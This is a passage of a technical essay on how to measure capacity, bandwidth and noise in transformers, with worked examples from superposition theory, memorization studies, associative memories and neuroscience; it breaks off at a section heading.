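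Components of a transformer generally have to share dimensions, unlike radio stations, which can have separate frequency bands. Each head in GPT-2 Small can write to up to 64 dimensions of the residual stream. Only twelve such subspaces fit into the stream's 768 dimensions without overlapping, and the model has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. The directions they write to are more like the patterns used in code division than like frequencies, but there are many more senders than patterns at right angles to each other. A component that reads from one direction therefore also picks up cross-talk from components that write to overlapping directions.

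Whatever a component writes to the residual stream remains at that token position until another component cancels it, whereas a radio signal is gone once it has passed. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads cancel signals by reading them and writing their negatives, which would free the dimensions for other uses. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution* identifies components that clear information this way. It also shows that such removal can mislead researchers who judge a component by multiplying its output directly by the unembedding matrix, because that method ignores what later components remove.

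C has the same limitation, because it compares only two components at a time. If a head in layer 2 adds 2 along some direction and a head in layer 5 subtracts 2, a component reading that direction in layer 9 receives nothing from the first head, but its coupling with that head is unchanged.

C describes only the linear read, and what happens after the read also depends on the other writers. Suppose one writer contributes 2 to the input of a ReLU neuron. If the rest of the stream contributes −3, the neuron outputs 0 with or without that writer. If the rest contributes 1, the writer raises the output from 1 to 3. In an attention head, raising one position's score reduces the attention to all the others.

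The map also has no noise distribution and no input probabilities, so nobody can calculate a capacity in bits from it. The map would be the same whether the model processed only English or random tokens.

Finally, a connection that the weights permit may carry no useful information. Wang says that the map shows potential connectivity. Strongly aligned neurons seem to be active together. In GPT-2 Small, 2,066 pairs have a cosine of at least 0.5, where chance predicts none. On ordinary text, these pairs' activations had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But two neurons can be active together because they respond to the same text, without either affecting the other.

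Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found large connections that do nothing useful. They trained a one-layer transformer and calculated its virtual weights between tokens, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to a possible next token favoured "utions", although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected the output, it made the prediction worse. Such weights arise because many connections share the residual stream's few dimensions.

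Turner and colleagues then estimated how much each virtual weight changed the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the average surprise by only about 0.01 nats. Some large weights were still useful, such as several sensible and helpful ones among the largest connections of a feature that responded to Chinese text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, Anthropic researchers had earlier found many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. A large connection is therefore worth testing, but its size is not evidence that the model uses it.

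Of the five parts in the check, a strong coupling identifies the sender, the medium and the reader, but not the message or the codebook. The experiments on inhibition heads come closer to a complete account because they also showed what the signal means when the mover head reads it.

### Three meanings of "bandwidth"

In engineering, bandwidth is a range of frequencies. A telephone line that carries frequencies from 300 to 3,400 hertz has a bandwidth of 3,100 hertz. People also use the word for a data rate in bits per second. Shannon's formula for a line with evenly spread, bell-shaped noise connects the two:

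capacity = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the power of the signal divided by that of the noise. If the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the telephone line can carry about 30,900 bits per second. If the two are equally strong, it can carry 3,100.

Elhage and colleagues use "bandwidth" to mean the number of dimensions in the residual stream. This number involves neither frequency nor time, and converting it to bits requires specifying how finely later layers can distinguish values in each dimension. They also suggest the word "memory", which suits the residual stream because information stays there until something removes it.

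"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" says the residual stream's bandwidth is probably in high demand, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLP layers have written to the stream, and together they have 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. The ratio makes a shortage plausible but doesn't prove one, since many neurons may be inactive or write similar things.

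Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, tested for a shortage by widening the residual stream. Diffusion transformers generate images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. At each step the network can predict either the clean image or the "velocity", which is the clean image minus the noise. Either prediction can be converted into the other, but when a plain network processed images in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, predicting the clean image worked and predicting the velocity failed. FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, was 10.19 when the network predicted the clean image and 139.83 when it predicted the velocity.

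A colour patch of this size has 768 numbers. For clean patches, 8 directions account for 90% of the variance, but the velocity needs 668 because it includes the noise. Liang and colleagues argue that a network predicting velocity has to carry the details of the noise through every layer to the output, which leaves less room for other information. When they gave the network a bypass from input to output with a single adjustable strength, velocity prediction reached an FID of 9.99.

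Hyper-Connections widen the stream itself by replacing it with several parallel streams. Each layer combines them into one vector of the usual width, processes it and writes the result back. This made the stream four times as wide with almost no extra computation, and velocity prediction no longer failed completely. Hyper-Connections also add learned links between the streams, so width was not the only change. Still, this result and the bypass result together are good evidence that the plain network had too little room to carry the noise.

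Liang and colleagues then assigned the extra streams to smaller areas within each patch. A large version of this design reached an FID of 1.71 on a standard image collection, but its training also used features from a separate image model, so the score doesn't isolate the benefit of a wider stream.

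## Putting a number on capacity

"Capacity" has even more meanings than "bandwidth". It can mean the number of bits per second that can cross a noisy channel, the number of features that fit into a layer, the number of logical operations a layer can carry out, or the amount of training data a network's weights can hold. These quantities have different units and rest on different assumptions, so converting one into another requires further facts.

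### The capacity of a noisy neuron

Shannon's capacity, the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input, depends on a noise law. For neurons, the usual textbook choice is the Poisson law, under which spikes occur independently of one another. A neuron that fires m spikes per time window on average then fires exactly n in a given window with probability

p(n) = mⁿ e⁻ᵐ / n!

Suppose a stimulus can set a neuron's firing rate anywhere between 0 and 100 spikes a second, and the rate stays constant within each 20-millisecond window. Suppose also that the reader knows when each window starts and counts the spikes in it. At the top rate, the neuron averages 2 spikes per window but is silent in e⁻², or 13.5%, of windows. At a rate of zero, it is always silent. A spike therefore proves that the rate was not zero, but a silent window can occur at any rate.

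In windows this short, the best input uses only the two extreme rates. If the stimulus picks the top rate with probability q, at least one spike occurs with probability 0.865q, and the mutual information is

I = H(0.865q) − q H(0.135),

where H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. This reaches its maximum of 0.707 bits when q is about 0.45, so the capacity is about 35 bits a second. If the stimulus picks the top rate only 10% of the time, the same neuron transmits 0.367 bits per window, or 18 bits a second. An experimenter whose stimuli rarely excite the neuron would measure about half its capacity.

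The other assumptions matter as much:

| Assumption | Capacity, bits per second |
|---|---|
| Windows of 20 milliseconds | 35 |
| Windows of 10 milliseconds | 44 |
| Windows of 1 millisecond | 52 |
| Windows of 20 milliseconds, lowest rate 10 spikes a second instead of 0 | 23 |

As the windows shrink further, the capacity approaches 53 bits a second, but the assumptions stop holding for real neurons long before that. After each spike a neuron can't fire again for a millisecond or so, so its spikes don't follow the Poisson law, and few stimuli could switch its rate a thousand times a second.

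### Seven quantities in one literature

Artificial networks have no counterpart to the Poisson law unless someone adds noise, so interpretability researchers usually mean something else by capacity. Shi and colleagues found seven such quantities in discussions of superposition alone. In the table, a layer has d dimensions and F features, at most k features are active at once, and each feature's direction w has length 1. "About" means that the formula leaves out constant factors.

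| Quantity | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Overcompleteness ratio | F/d | Features per dimension |
| Feature capacity of feature i | 1 / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² | The share of a dimension that one feature has to itself |
| Welch bound | √((F − d) / (d(F − 1))) | The smallest possible value of the largest overlap |
| Linear-access width | About k² log F / ε² | Dimensions that let one linear map read every feature to within ε |
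| Sparse-recovery width | About k log(F/k) | Dimensions that let a decoder exploiting sparsity recover every feature |
| Information-theoretic capacity | At most d log₂(1 + 2R/δ) | Bits in a vector whose numbers lie between −R and R and differ by at least δ |
| Computational capacity | At most about n²/log n | New features that n neurons can compute, for certain families of tasks |

The top three are purely geometric. When toy networks store five features in two dimensions, they form a regular pentagon, which has an overcompleteness ratio of 2.5. Each direction has a dot product of 0.309 with two of the others and −0.809 with the remaining two. The squares of these dot products, plus 1 for the direction's overlap with itself, add up to 2.5, so each feature's capacity is 1/2.5, or 0.4. The five capacities add up to 2, and in general their sum can't exceed the number of dimensions. Each feature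 in an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2, and each feature in a triangle has a capacity of 2/3.

The Welch bound for five directions in a plane is 0.61, but no arrangement has a largest overlap below the pentagon's 0.81, so the bound is not always attainable. It is also a poor guide to how many features fit. In 768 dimensions, it rises only from 0.0342 for 7,680 features to 0.0361 for 768,000, and it never exceeds 0.0361. None of these geometric quantities involves a decoder or the data. The capacities of the triangle's three features add up to exactly two dimensions, but when all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the result is the same as when none is active.

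Each recovery width applies to a particular decoder. Suppose that a layer has F = 1,000,000 features and at most k = 20 are active at once. A linear reader needs a width on the order of k² log F, or about 5,500, far more than the k log(F/k), or about 220, needed by a decoder that solves for the active features. These estimates leave out constants and the factor for accuracy, so they only show how the widths grow. With 40 active features instead of 20, they rise to about 22,000 and 400. Keeping 20 active but raising the total from a million features to a trillion only roughly doubles the original figures. The required width therefore depends much more on how many features are active together than on how many the layer has.

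Both widths guarantee recovery for every combination of k features. A layer may need fewer dimensions if its data never produce the worst combinations. The sparse decoder also needs suitable directions, such as random ones, because wide separation alone is not enough.

The number of distinct messages a vector can carry depends on how precisely the reader can distinguish its values. If a vector has 768 numbers between −8 and 8, and the reader can distinguish steps of 1, each number has 17 possible values and the vector holds at most about 3,100 bits. With steps of 1/16 the limit is about 6,100 bits, and with steps of 0.001 it is about 10,700. The limit grows without bound as the steps shrink, so a layer's width alone sets no maximum on how many bits it can hold.

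Which quantity to use depends on the claim. The linear-access width is the relevant quantity for a claim that later MLP units can read all of a layer's features with a linear map. The message count is the relevant quantity for restoring a whole prompt from a stored vector. A claim that a layer has "run out of room" for a computation calls for the computational limit, which is much lower than the number of features the layer can store.

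### Why computing takes more room than storing

A layer with 1,000 dimensions can fit over five billion directions with no two having a dot product above 0.3, and doubling the dimensions squares that number. In this sense a layer can store exponentially many features, provided that few are active at once. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that the limit on computing new features is far lower.

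They argue by counting the bits in the weights. Suppose a network has to rearrange F true-or-false features into any order its designer chooses. There are F! orders (F × (F − 1) × … × 1), and each needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂ F! bits, which is roughly F log₂ F. A layer with 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs has a million weights. At 8 bits each, they contain 8 million bits, enough for about 460,000 features. Since the number of weights grows with the square of the number of neurons n, the largest F grows as n²/log n.

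The same limit holds for computing a chosen list of pairwise "and" operations. It applies to any architecture and activation function, because it follows only from comparing the number of possible tasks with the number of possible weight settings. Adler and Shavit show that allowing some errors does not remove it. They also construct networks that come close to it, needing about √F log F neurons for F "and" operations. One of their techniques is feature channel coding, which later appeared in trained toy networks.

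The limit applies to a network that could perform any task of the given kind with the right weights. A single task may need far fewer weights. Leaving the features in their original order, for instance, takes almost none. The limit also applies only when the output features are in superposition. That is why Hänni and colleagues could get every pairwise "and" from one wide enough random layer. Each "and" had its own readout weights, which lie outside the layer.

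In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also give each operation its own readout and ask how many dimensions the stored vector needs. They give each feature a random direction, activate k of the F features at random, and compute the "and" of every pair. For features i and j, a unit adds the vector's dot products with the two features' directions. Without cross-talk, the total would be the number of active features in the pair (0, 1 or 2), so the unit outputs "true" if the total exceeds a threshold such as 1.5.

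The number of dimensions depends on where the threshold is and on what counts as success. If F is far larger than k, the requirements are these multiples of k ln F:

| Standard of success | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The average number of wrong answers per input approaches zero | 16 | 4 |
| Every answer is right on almost every input | 8 | 2 |

The average criterion is harder to satisfy because errors come in clusters. If cross-talk makes one active feature look unusually strong, the error affects every pair that includes that feature. Large errors on a few inputs can then dominate the average even when nearly all inputs come out perfect. In the title's geometry, a ball describes the extremes that cross-talk could reach if it were independent for every pair, and a box inside the ball describes what happens when pairs share features.

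In one simulation with 1,024 active features, none of the 4,096 random trials had an error, yet the exact expected number of errors per trial was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. This discrepancy required an unrealistically large number of features, 1,024⁶⁴. With 1,024⁴ features and roughly 370,000 dimensions, 2 of 4,096 trials had no errors at a threshold of 1.5, compared with 3,984 at a threshold of about 1.6. The stored vector was the same size in both cases, so a shortage of dimensions can't fully explain the failures at 1.5.

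Li and colleagues also show that the requirement grows as k² ln F if an adversary picks the active features after seeing the directions. If the layer can use a non-linear code instead of adding up directions, about 2k dimensions are enough for every pairwise "and", though that code involves very large numbers with tiny differences between them. Any figure for computational capacity therefore has to come with the code, the readout, the choice of inputs and the standard of success.

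### Effective features

All these formulas assume that the researcher knows the features. For trained networks, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate a count from a sparse autoencoder's output. They add up each autoencoder feature's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives its share pᵢ. The number of effective features is

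2^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Four features with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits, like Shannon's four-letter source, so they count as 2^1.75, or about 3.4, effective features. Four features with equal shares would count as 4. Dividing the number of effective features by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means there are more effective features than neurons.

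Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that squeezed 20 features through five neurons. Their estimate from autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with a reference value they computed from the networks' weights. In another test, dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, reduced the number of effective features by up to half. The estimate is useful here because dropout tends to spread each feature over several neurons, so a researcher who only counted polysemantic neurons might have concluded that superposition had increased.

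Citing Shannon's theorem about compression, Bereska and colleagues describe the result as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. This overstates the result, because Shannon's theorem concerns the average length of coded messages, and the shares are not the probabilities of messages. The four independent features in the example need four dimensions to avoid overlapping, not 3.4, however weak two of them are. A feature that is always active at the same strength would get a large share although it carries no information.

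The count is better understood as a measure of how evenly activity is spread across features. It also depends on the autoencoder. With a weak penalty on activity, the count kept growing as the autoencoder got larger. For the first MLP layer of the small language model Pythia 70M, the paper's text gives 5,600 effective features out of 21,000 active ones, while a figure caption gives 10,000. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks under identical settings rather than relying on absolute counts.

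### A hidden state against a token

A language model that reasons in writing passes each step on to itself as a token. Some researchers instead let the model pass on a hidden state, the vector from which it would have chosen the token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a hidden state has about 2,700 times the bandwidth of a token. A token holds about 15 bits, enough to number a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, while a hidden state of 2,560 16-bit numbers holds 40,960 bits.

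The larger figure is the vector's storage size. It would be a capacity only if the sender could produce every pattern of bits and the reader could tell them all apart. The 15 bits are also a maximum, because a token the reader could have predicted carries almost no information. If a model gives "Obama" a probability of 99% after "Barack", seeing "Obama" supplies about 0.015 bits.

To get a capacity, someone first has to say how finely the reader distinguishes values. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, use the formula

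capacity = (number of vectors) × (effective coordinates) × log₂ B,

where B is the number of values that the reader can distinguish in each coordinate. If it can tell four values apart in each of 100 coordinates, one vector can carry 200 bits, or 13 tokens' worth. With eight values in all 2,560 coordinates the figure would be 7,680 bits. Both examples assume that every combination of values can occur. The rounding experiments of von Strauss suggest that the last bits of each number matter little for telling prompts apart.

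In a running model, the input text also limits how much information a hidden state can carry. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains at most 15,000 bits by Zhu and colleagues' own figure, so no hidden state can carry 40,960 bits about it. A reader that already has the prompt and the weights could compute the state for itself, as Shannon's second machine could compute the digits of π, so the state gives that reader no new information in Shannon's sense. It can still save the reader from repeating a long calculation, which is a gain in usable information. A randomly chosen token does give the reader new information, because it shows which token the draw selected.

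A vector's reader is usually the rest of a trained network, which may be unable to use most of what the vector could hold. In the most direct measurement, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) placed 190 adjustable vectors in front of a small language model's input, kept the model's weights fixed, and trained the vectors to make the model reproduce random sequences of tokens. The vectors stored 0.19 bits per number, or about 36 bits for each vector of 192 numbers. A token from this model's vocabulary of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so each vector stored a little over three tokens. Judged by its storage size, at 16 bits per number, it could hold 279.

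That figure is a lower limit from one run on a very small model, and it was still rising slowly when training stopped. Tan and colleagues also cite a proof that a transformer built for the purpose could memorise far more from a prompt of vectors. The low figure therefore seems to come from the fixed network and the training method, and a better-matched network would probably extract more.

Liu and colleagues' experiment tests usefulness for a task. They trained a compressor to turn web search results into a few vectors, and gave these to a language model with fixed weights in place of the text. Across four question-answering datasets and two models, this cut the total number of tokens by 70% to 89%, and the answers were more accurate than with the full text. But most of the text was irrelevant. In one example, the model needed only a racing driver's name from a long page about a race. The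 compressor had access to the question and the model's current reasoning, so it could leave out most of the text. The savings therefore do not measure how many bits a vector carries.

### Measuring what the weights hold

Weights also have a storage size, usually 16 or 32 bits each, and again the usable amount is smaller. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures the usable amount with code lengths. Any model that assigns probabilities to tokens can compress them, using about −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/2,048 takes 11. If training on a text lets the model compress that text into fewer bits than would otherwise be possible, the weights must contain information about it.

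With ordinary text, a short code might mean either that the model memorized the text or that it learned the language well. A model can complete "2¹⁰⁰ =" by recalling the answer or calculating it. Morris and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the trained model gave every correct token a probability of 1/2, the code would be 64 bits long, and the weights would account for the other 640.

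They added up these savings over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. The total rose with dataset size at first, then levelled off. They took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences. Across all model sizes, the capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

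Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average measured capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower limits on what the networks could hold, because training may not find the best weights.

Other studies have reported quite different values:

| Study | What the network had to store | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences, training from scratch | 3.51 at 16 bits, 3.83 at 32 bits |
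| Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, 2024 | Synthetic facts | About 2 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, retraining all the weights | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, training an adapter only | 2.0 to 3.4 |

Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the information in the facts. A sentence giving a university's founding year may have 15 tokens, but if the year could be any of about 500, the fact contains only about 9 bits. The network also has to learn how the sentences are phrased and which name each fact belongs to. Their figure of 2 bits per parameter required training on each fact about 1,000 times, and with 100 times it was closer to 1. Morris and colleagues used different data, training and counting methods, so the gap between 2 and their 3.6 has no single established cause.

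The lowest recent figure for whole networks is 0.785 bits per parameter, from Song and Ye's *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026). They trained two-layer transformers to learn one random label for each four-token input. They used Morris and colleagues' definition of capacity, but the random sequences in that earlier work gave a network something to learn at each of 64 positions. That could explain part of why Song and Ye's figure is lower, as could the training procedure.

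Song and Ye also found that networks take much longer to memorise as they fill up. Under their fitted formula, a network needs about 37 passes through the data to memorise a random dataset that takes up 10% of its capacity, and about 3,100 for one that takes up 50%. A researcher who stops training early will therefore measure a lower capacity. A network with enough capacity to memorise its training data won't necessarily do so. On modular arithmetic, some of their small networks learned the general rule straight away, although they had more than enough capacity to memorise all the training examples.

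### What limits an adapter

An adapter is a small set of new weights trained while the original model's weights stay fixed. In the popular LoRA method, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the model's large ones. Tan and colleagues repeated the random-token experiment with such adapters on a model with 2.2 million parameters, varying one factor at a time.

Three adapters with about 37,000 weights each stored different amounts depending on which layers they were on. The adapter on the MLP layers reached 3.06 bits per weight, the one on the attention layers 2.03, and the one on both 2.99. Training time also affected the measurements, which were 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000.

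The fixed model had an even larger effect. An adapter stored only 0.71 bits per weight on a model with random weights, against 2.80 on a model trained on Wikipedia text. The gap arose because the random model's output scores were all small, so no token could get a probability above about 2%, whatever the adapter did. At that probability, encoding each token still takes over 5 of its original 11 bits. When Tan and colleagues added one adjustable number that multiplied all the output scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight on the random model and 2.96 on the trained one. The adapter therefore had room for the information even without a trained model's features, but the small output scores had limited how much of it could show up in the output.

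How much of its capacity an adapter uses depends on its training objective. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in the training examples of a task. Training directly on the correct answers stored 92% of the secrets' bits. Reinforcement learning stored none, because it only rewarded answers the model produced itself, and the model hardly ever guessed a secret.

### Perceptrons and associative memories

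Bits per parameter is an old measure of capacity. A perceptron is a single unit that outputs yes or no depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. *A Practical Approach to Sizing Neural Networks* (Friedland, Metere and Krell, 2018) describes how the physicist David MacKay treated the perceptron as a Shannon communication scheme. Training encodes a list of yes-or-no labels as weights. The receiver gets the weights and the unlabelled points, and must work out the labels.

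With k adjustable weights, including the threshold, a perceptron can give n points in general position

2 × Σ C(n − 1, l), for l from 0 to k − 1,

different sets of labels, where C(n − 1, l) is the number of ways to choose l things from n − 1. Take two inputs and a threshold, so that k = 3. For three points the formula gives 8, which is every possible labelling. For four points it gives 14 out of 16. The two missing ones are "exactly one input is true" and its opposite, which no perceptron can compute. For six points it gives 32 out of 64.

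A perceptron can therefore store any k labels, or 1 bit per weight. If it only has to succeed on typical random labels, the limit is about 2k, or 2 bits per weight. Exactly half of all labellings are possible at n = 2k, and for large k the proportion falls steeply around that point from nearly all to nearly none. Friedland and colleagues use the stricter figure of 1 bit per weight to estimate how large a network has to be for a given dataset.

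Associative memories, which recover a whole pattern from a damaged copy, have similar limits. In the network that John Hopfield described in 1982, each of N units is +1 or −1. To set the weight between two units, the designer multiplies their values in each stored pattern and adds up the products. The network recalls a pattern without a separate decoder. Its units start with the values in the damaged copy, and each one repeatedly takes the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs.

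Such a network with N units can hold about 0.138N random patterns if about 1.6% of the recalled values are allowed to be wrong. With 1,000 units, that is 138 patterns of 1,000 bits each. The network has 499,500 different weights, so it stores slightly under 0.28 bits per weight. If it has to recall every pattern perfectly, the limit falls to about N/(4 ln N), or 36 patterns, which is 0.07 bits per weight. Li and colleagues cite this dependence of capacity on how accurate recall must be as a forerunner of their own result.

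Capacity also depends heavily on the rule for setting the weights. Each unit in an associative memory is a perceptron, and Elizabeth Gardner showed in 1988 that such units can reach 2 bits per weight with the best possible weights. This limit applies to single-layer networks and exact yes-or-no answers, so a transformer's 3.6 bits do not break it. Morris and colleagues' measure also gives partial credit. A model that raises a token's probability from 1/2,048 to 1/4 has saved 9 bits, even though it is still unsure of the answer.

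### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If models store a fairly constant number of bits of factual knowledge per parameter, we should be able to roughly estimate a model's size, which many companies keep secret, from how much it knows. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, collected 1,400 questions about facts that nobody can work out by reasoning, such as the founding year of an obscure museum. Across 93 models of known size, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variance in that share.

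This relationship is a line fitted to the scores, so it does not depend on whether the true figure is 2 or 3.6 bits. Its 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about three in each direction, so a model estimated at a trillion parameters could have anywhere from about 330 billion to 3 trillion. Models that refuse many questions will seem smaller than they are.

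## Measuring signal and noise in a network without random noise

Interpretability papers describe overlapping features, badly reconstructed activations and rounded numbers as noise, although a forward pass normally contains nothing random. Most of this "noise" is identical each time the network runs on the same text, but neuroscientists' standard methods for measuring and reducing noise assume that it varies between repeats.

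### Repeating a stimulus

When an experimenter shows an animal the same picture many times, a neuron fires a different number of spikes each time. Neuroscientists usually treat the average count as the signal and the scatter around it as noise. Suppose the counts have a standard deviation σ of 8 spikes. If the trials are independent, their variances add, so the sum of n trials has a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard deviation of the average is therefore

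σ / √n.

With 16 trials it falls from 8 spikes to 2, and halving it again takes 64 trials.

Some of this scatter may not be random. *Variance in population firing rate as a measure of slow time-scale correlation* points out that it may partly reflect the activity of neurons that the experimenter did not record.

An animal often sees something only once, so its brain has to average over neurons instead of trials. This works less well if the neurons share errors. Neuroscientists measure how much they share with the *noise correlation*, the ordinary correlation coefficient between two neurons' spike counts over repeats of one stimulus. In V1, Jun and colleagues found median values of 0.15 to 0.19 when monkeys saw a single grating.

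*Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception* uses a formula for what this does to a reader that adds up M similar neurons, each with mean count X, standard deviation σ and correlation r with every other:

signal-to-noise ratio = MX / √(Mσ² + M(M − 1)rσ²).

If r is 0, 100 neurons have 10 times the ratio of a single neuron, but only 2.51 times if r is 0.15. When r is 0.15, adding more neurons cannot raise the ratio above 2.58 times that of a single neuron.

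Correlated noise can also help. Suppose that two neurons' average responses each change by 1 between two stimuli, and that their noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If both responses rise, the reader adds them and gets a signal of 2 with noise of √3, a ratio of 1.15. If one rises and the other falls, the reader subtracts them. The signal is still 2, but much of the shared noise cancels, leaving noise of 1 and a ratio of 2. With independent noise, the ratio would be 1.41 in both cases. According to *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, the effect depends mainly on whether the neurons' noise correlation has the same sign as their *signal correlation*, which measures whether their average responses change together.

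Researchers disagree about whether shared noise sets a limit for a whole brain area. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in mouse V1 while the mice watched moving gratings. They measured how well a linear decoder could tell the directions apart, using a quantity that simply adds up for independent neurons. It grew more and more slowly as they included more neurons. When they shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which removes shared noise, it grew in a straight line. They fitted the real data with

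information from N neurons = 1 / (1/(cN) + 1/I∞),

where c is the average contribution of a neuron without the limit and I∞ is the limit. Tens of thousands of neurons, out of the hundreds of thousands in the area, would then hold 95% of the information.

Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed recordings of about 17,600 to 21,500 neurons in each of five mice and found no such limit. Their fit for one mouse implies that each doubling of a large population increases the information by about 43%. Their extrapolation is more convincing because they had over 50 times as many neurons per recording, but it still assumes that the measured trends continue. Both teams agree that shared noise makes V1 highly redundant.

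Even the name "noise correlation" may be misleading. Kim, Panichello and Moore (2026), in *Condition-Dependent Noise Correlations without Condition-Dependent Spike Counts*, found that these correlations in monkeys' prefrontal cortex can differ between task conditions when the neurons' average spike counts do not. A reader that could detect the correlations would get information about the task from them.

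### What to vary instead

If a researcher runs the same film review through a network 16 times, the network produces 16 identical activation vectors. The variance over repeats is zero, so any readout that responds to the review at all has an infinite signal-to-noise ratio, even if it separates positive reviews from negative ones badly. A useful ratio therefore has to compare responses to different inputs.

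Suppose the readout along the sentiment direction averages 2.6 for positive reviews and −1.4 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1.56 within each group. The averages are 4 apart, or 2.6 standard deviations. If both groups follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies 90% of reviews correctly. If a more uniform set of reviews had the same averages but a standard deviation of 1, the same threshold would classify 98% correctly. The network is the same in both cases, so anyone who reports the separation in standard deviations has to describe the inputs as well.

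Papers use "noise" for at least six things:

| What papers call noise | Where it comes from | If the same input is repeated | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-talk | Other active features with overlapping directions | The same | Fewer active features, or a better readout |
| Autoencoder residual | Activity that a sparse autoencoder fails to rebuild | The same | A better autoencoder |
| Variation across inputs | Differences between inputs with the same label | The same | More uniform inputs, or averaging over inputs |
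| Rounding | Limited numerical precision | Normally the same | Finer steps |
| Dropout | Units that training switches off at random | Different | Switching dropout off, or averaging |
| Sampling of text | A random draw of the next token | Different | Always taking the top-scoring token, or averaging |

Only dropout and sampling behave like a neuron's trial-to-trial variation.

### Splitting a readout into three parts

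Shi and colleagues write the activation vector h as a sum of feature directions w, each multiplied by its feature's value f, plus a remainder e that the features do not explain. A linear readout of feature i along some direction v then splits into three terms:

v · h = (v · wᵢ)fᵢ + Σ (v · wⱼ)fⱼ + v · e, with the sum over every j other than i.

The first term is the signal, the second is the cross-talk and the third is the residual.

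Suppose that feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and the value 2, feature 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the value 1, and the remainder is (0.1, −0.2). The activations are then (2.7, 0.6). Reading feature 1 along its own direction gives 2.7, made up of a signal of 2, cross-talk of 0.6 from feature 2 and a residual of 0.1.

The direction (1, −0.75) is a better readout. It is perpendicular to feature 2, so the cross-talk disappears, and the result is 2.25. But the residual term grows from 0.1 to 0.25 because this direction is longer and picks up more of the remainder.

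The boundary between cross-talk and residual depends on the researcher's list of features. If the researcher had never identified feature 2, the same 0.6 would count as residual.

### Twenty active features in 768 dimensions

Suppose a layer with 768 dimensions stores 100,000 features along random directions of length 1. On each input, 20 features are active with a value of 1, the rest are 0, and there is no residual. The reader takes the dot product of the activations with each feature's direction.

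For an active feature, the signal is 1. The cross-talk is the sum of 19 dot products between random directions, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/768. The variance of the cross-talk is therefore

19/768 ≈ 0.025,

and its standard deviation is about 0.157. Dividing the squared signal by this variance gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 40.

Even with a ratio of 40, the reader can mistake many inactive features for active ones, because it has to reject 99,980 of them. Each inactive feature picks up cross-talk from all 20 active features, with a standard deviation of √(20/768), or 0.161. If the reader counts a feature as active when its readout exceeds 0.5, cross-talk has to reach 3.1 standard deviations to cause a false alarm. Assuming cross-talk is normally distributed, this happens with a probability of about 0.00097. That gives about 97 false alarms on each input, so fewer than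 a fifth of the features counted as active are really active.

| Threshold | Inactive features that appear active, per input | Active features missed, per input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes nearly all the false alarms, but the reader misses an active feature on many inputs. Doubling the number of active features from 20 to 40 only halves the signal-to-noise ratio, but it raises the number of false alarms at a threshold of 0.5 from 97 to about 1,400.

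These figures use a Gaussian approximation, which treats the cross-talk as following a bell curve because it is a sum of many small, independent terms. The approximation is good for random directions in 768 dimensions, but it may fail in a trained network, where directions are not random and some features tend to occur together. The number of false alarms depends on the far end of the curve, so even modest departures from a bell curve can change that number greatly.

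The bell curve also describes a random choice of directions that happened once. Nothing is random after that, so the same input always produces the same false alarms.

### Why averaging does not remove cross-talk

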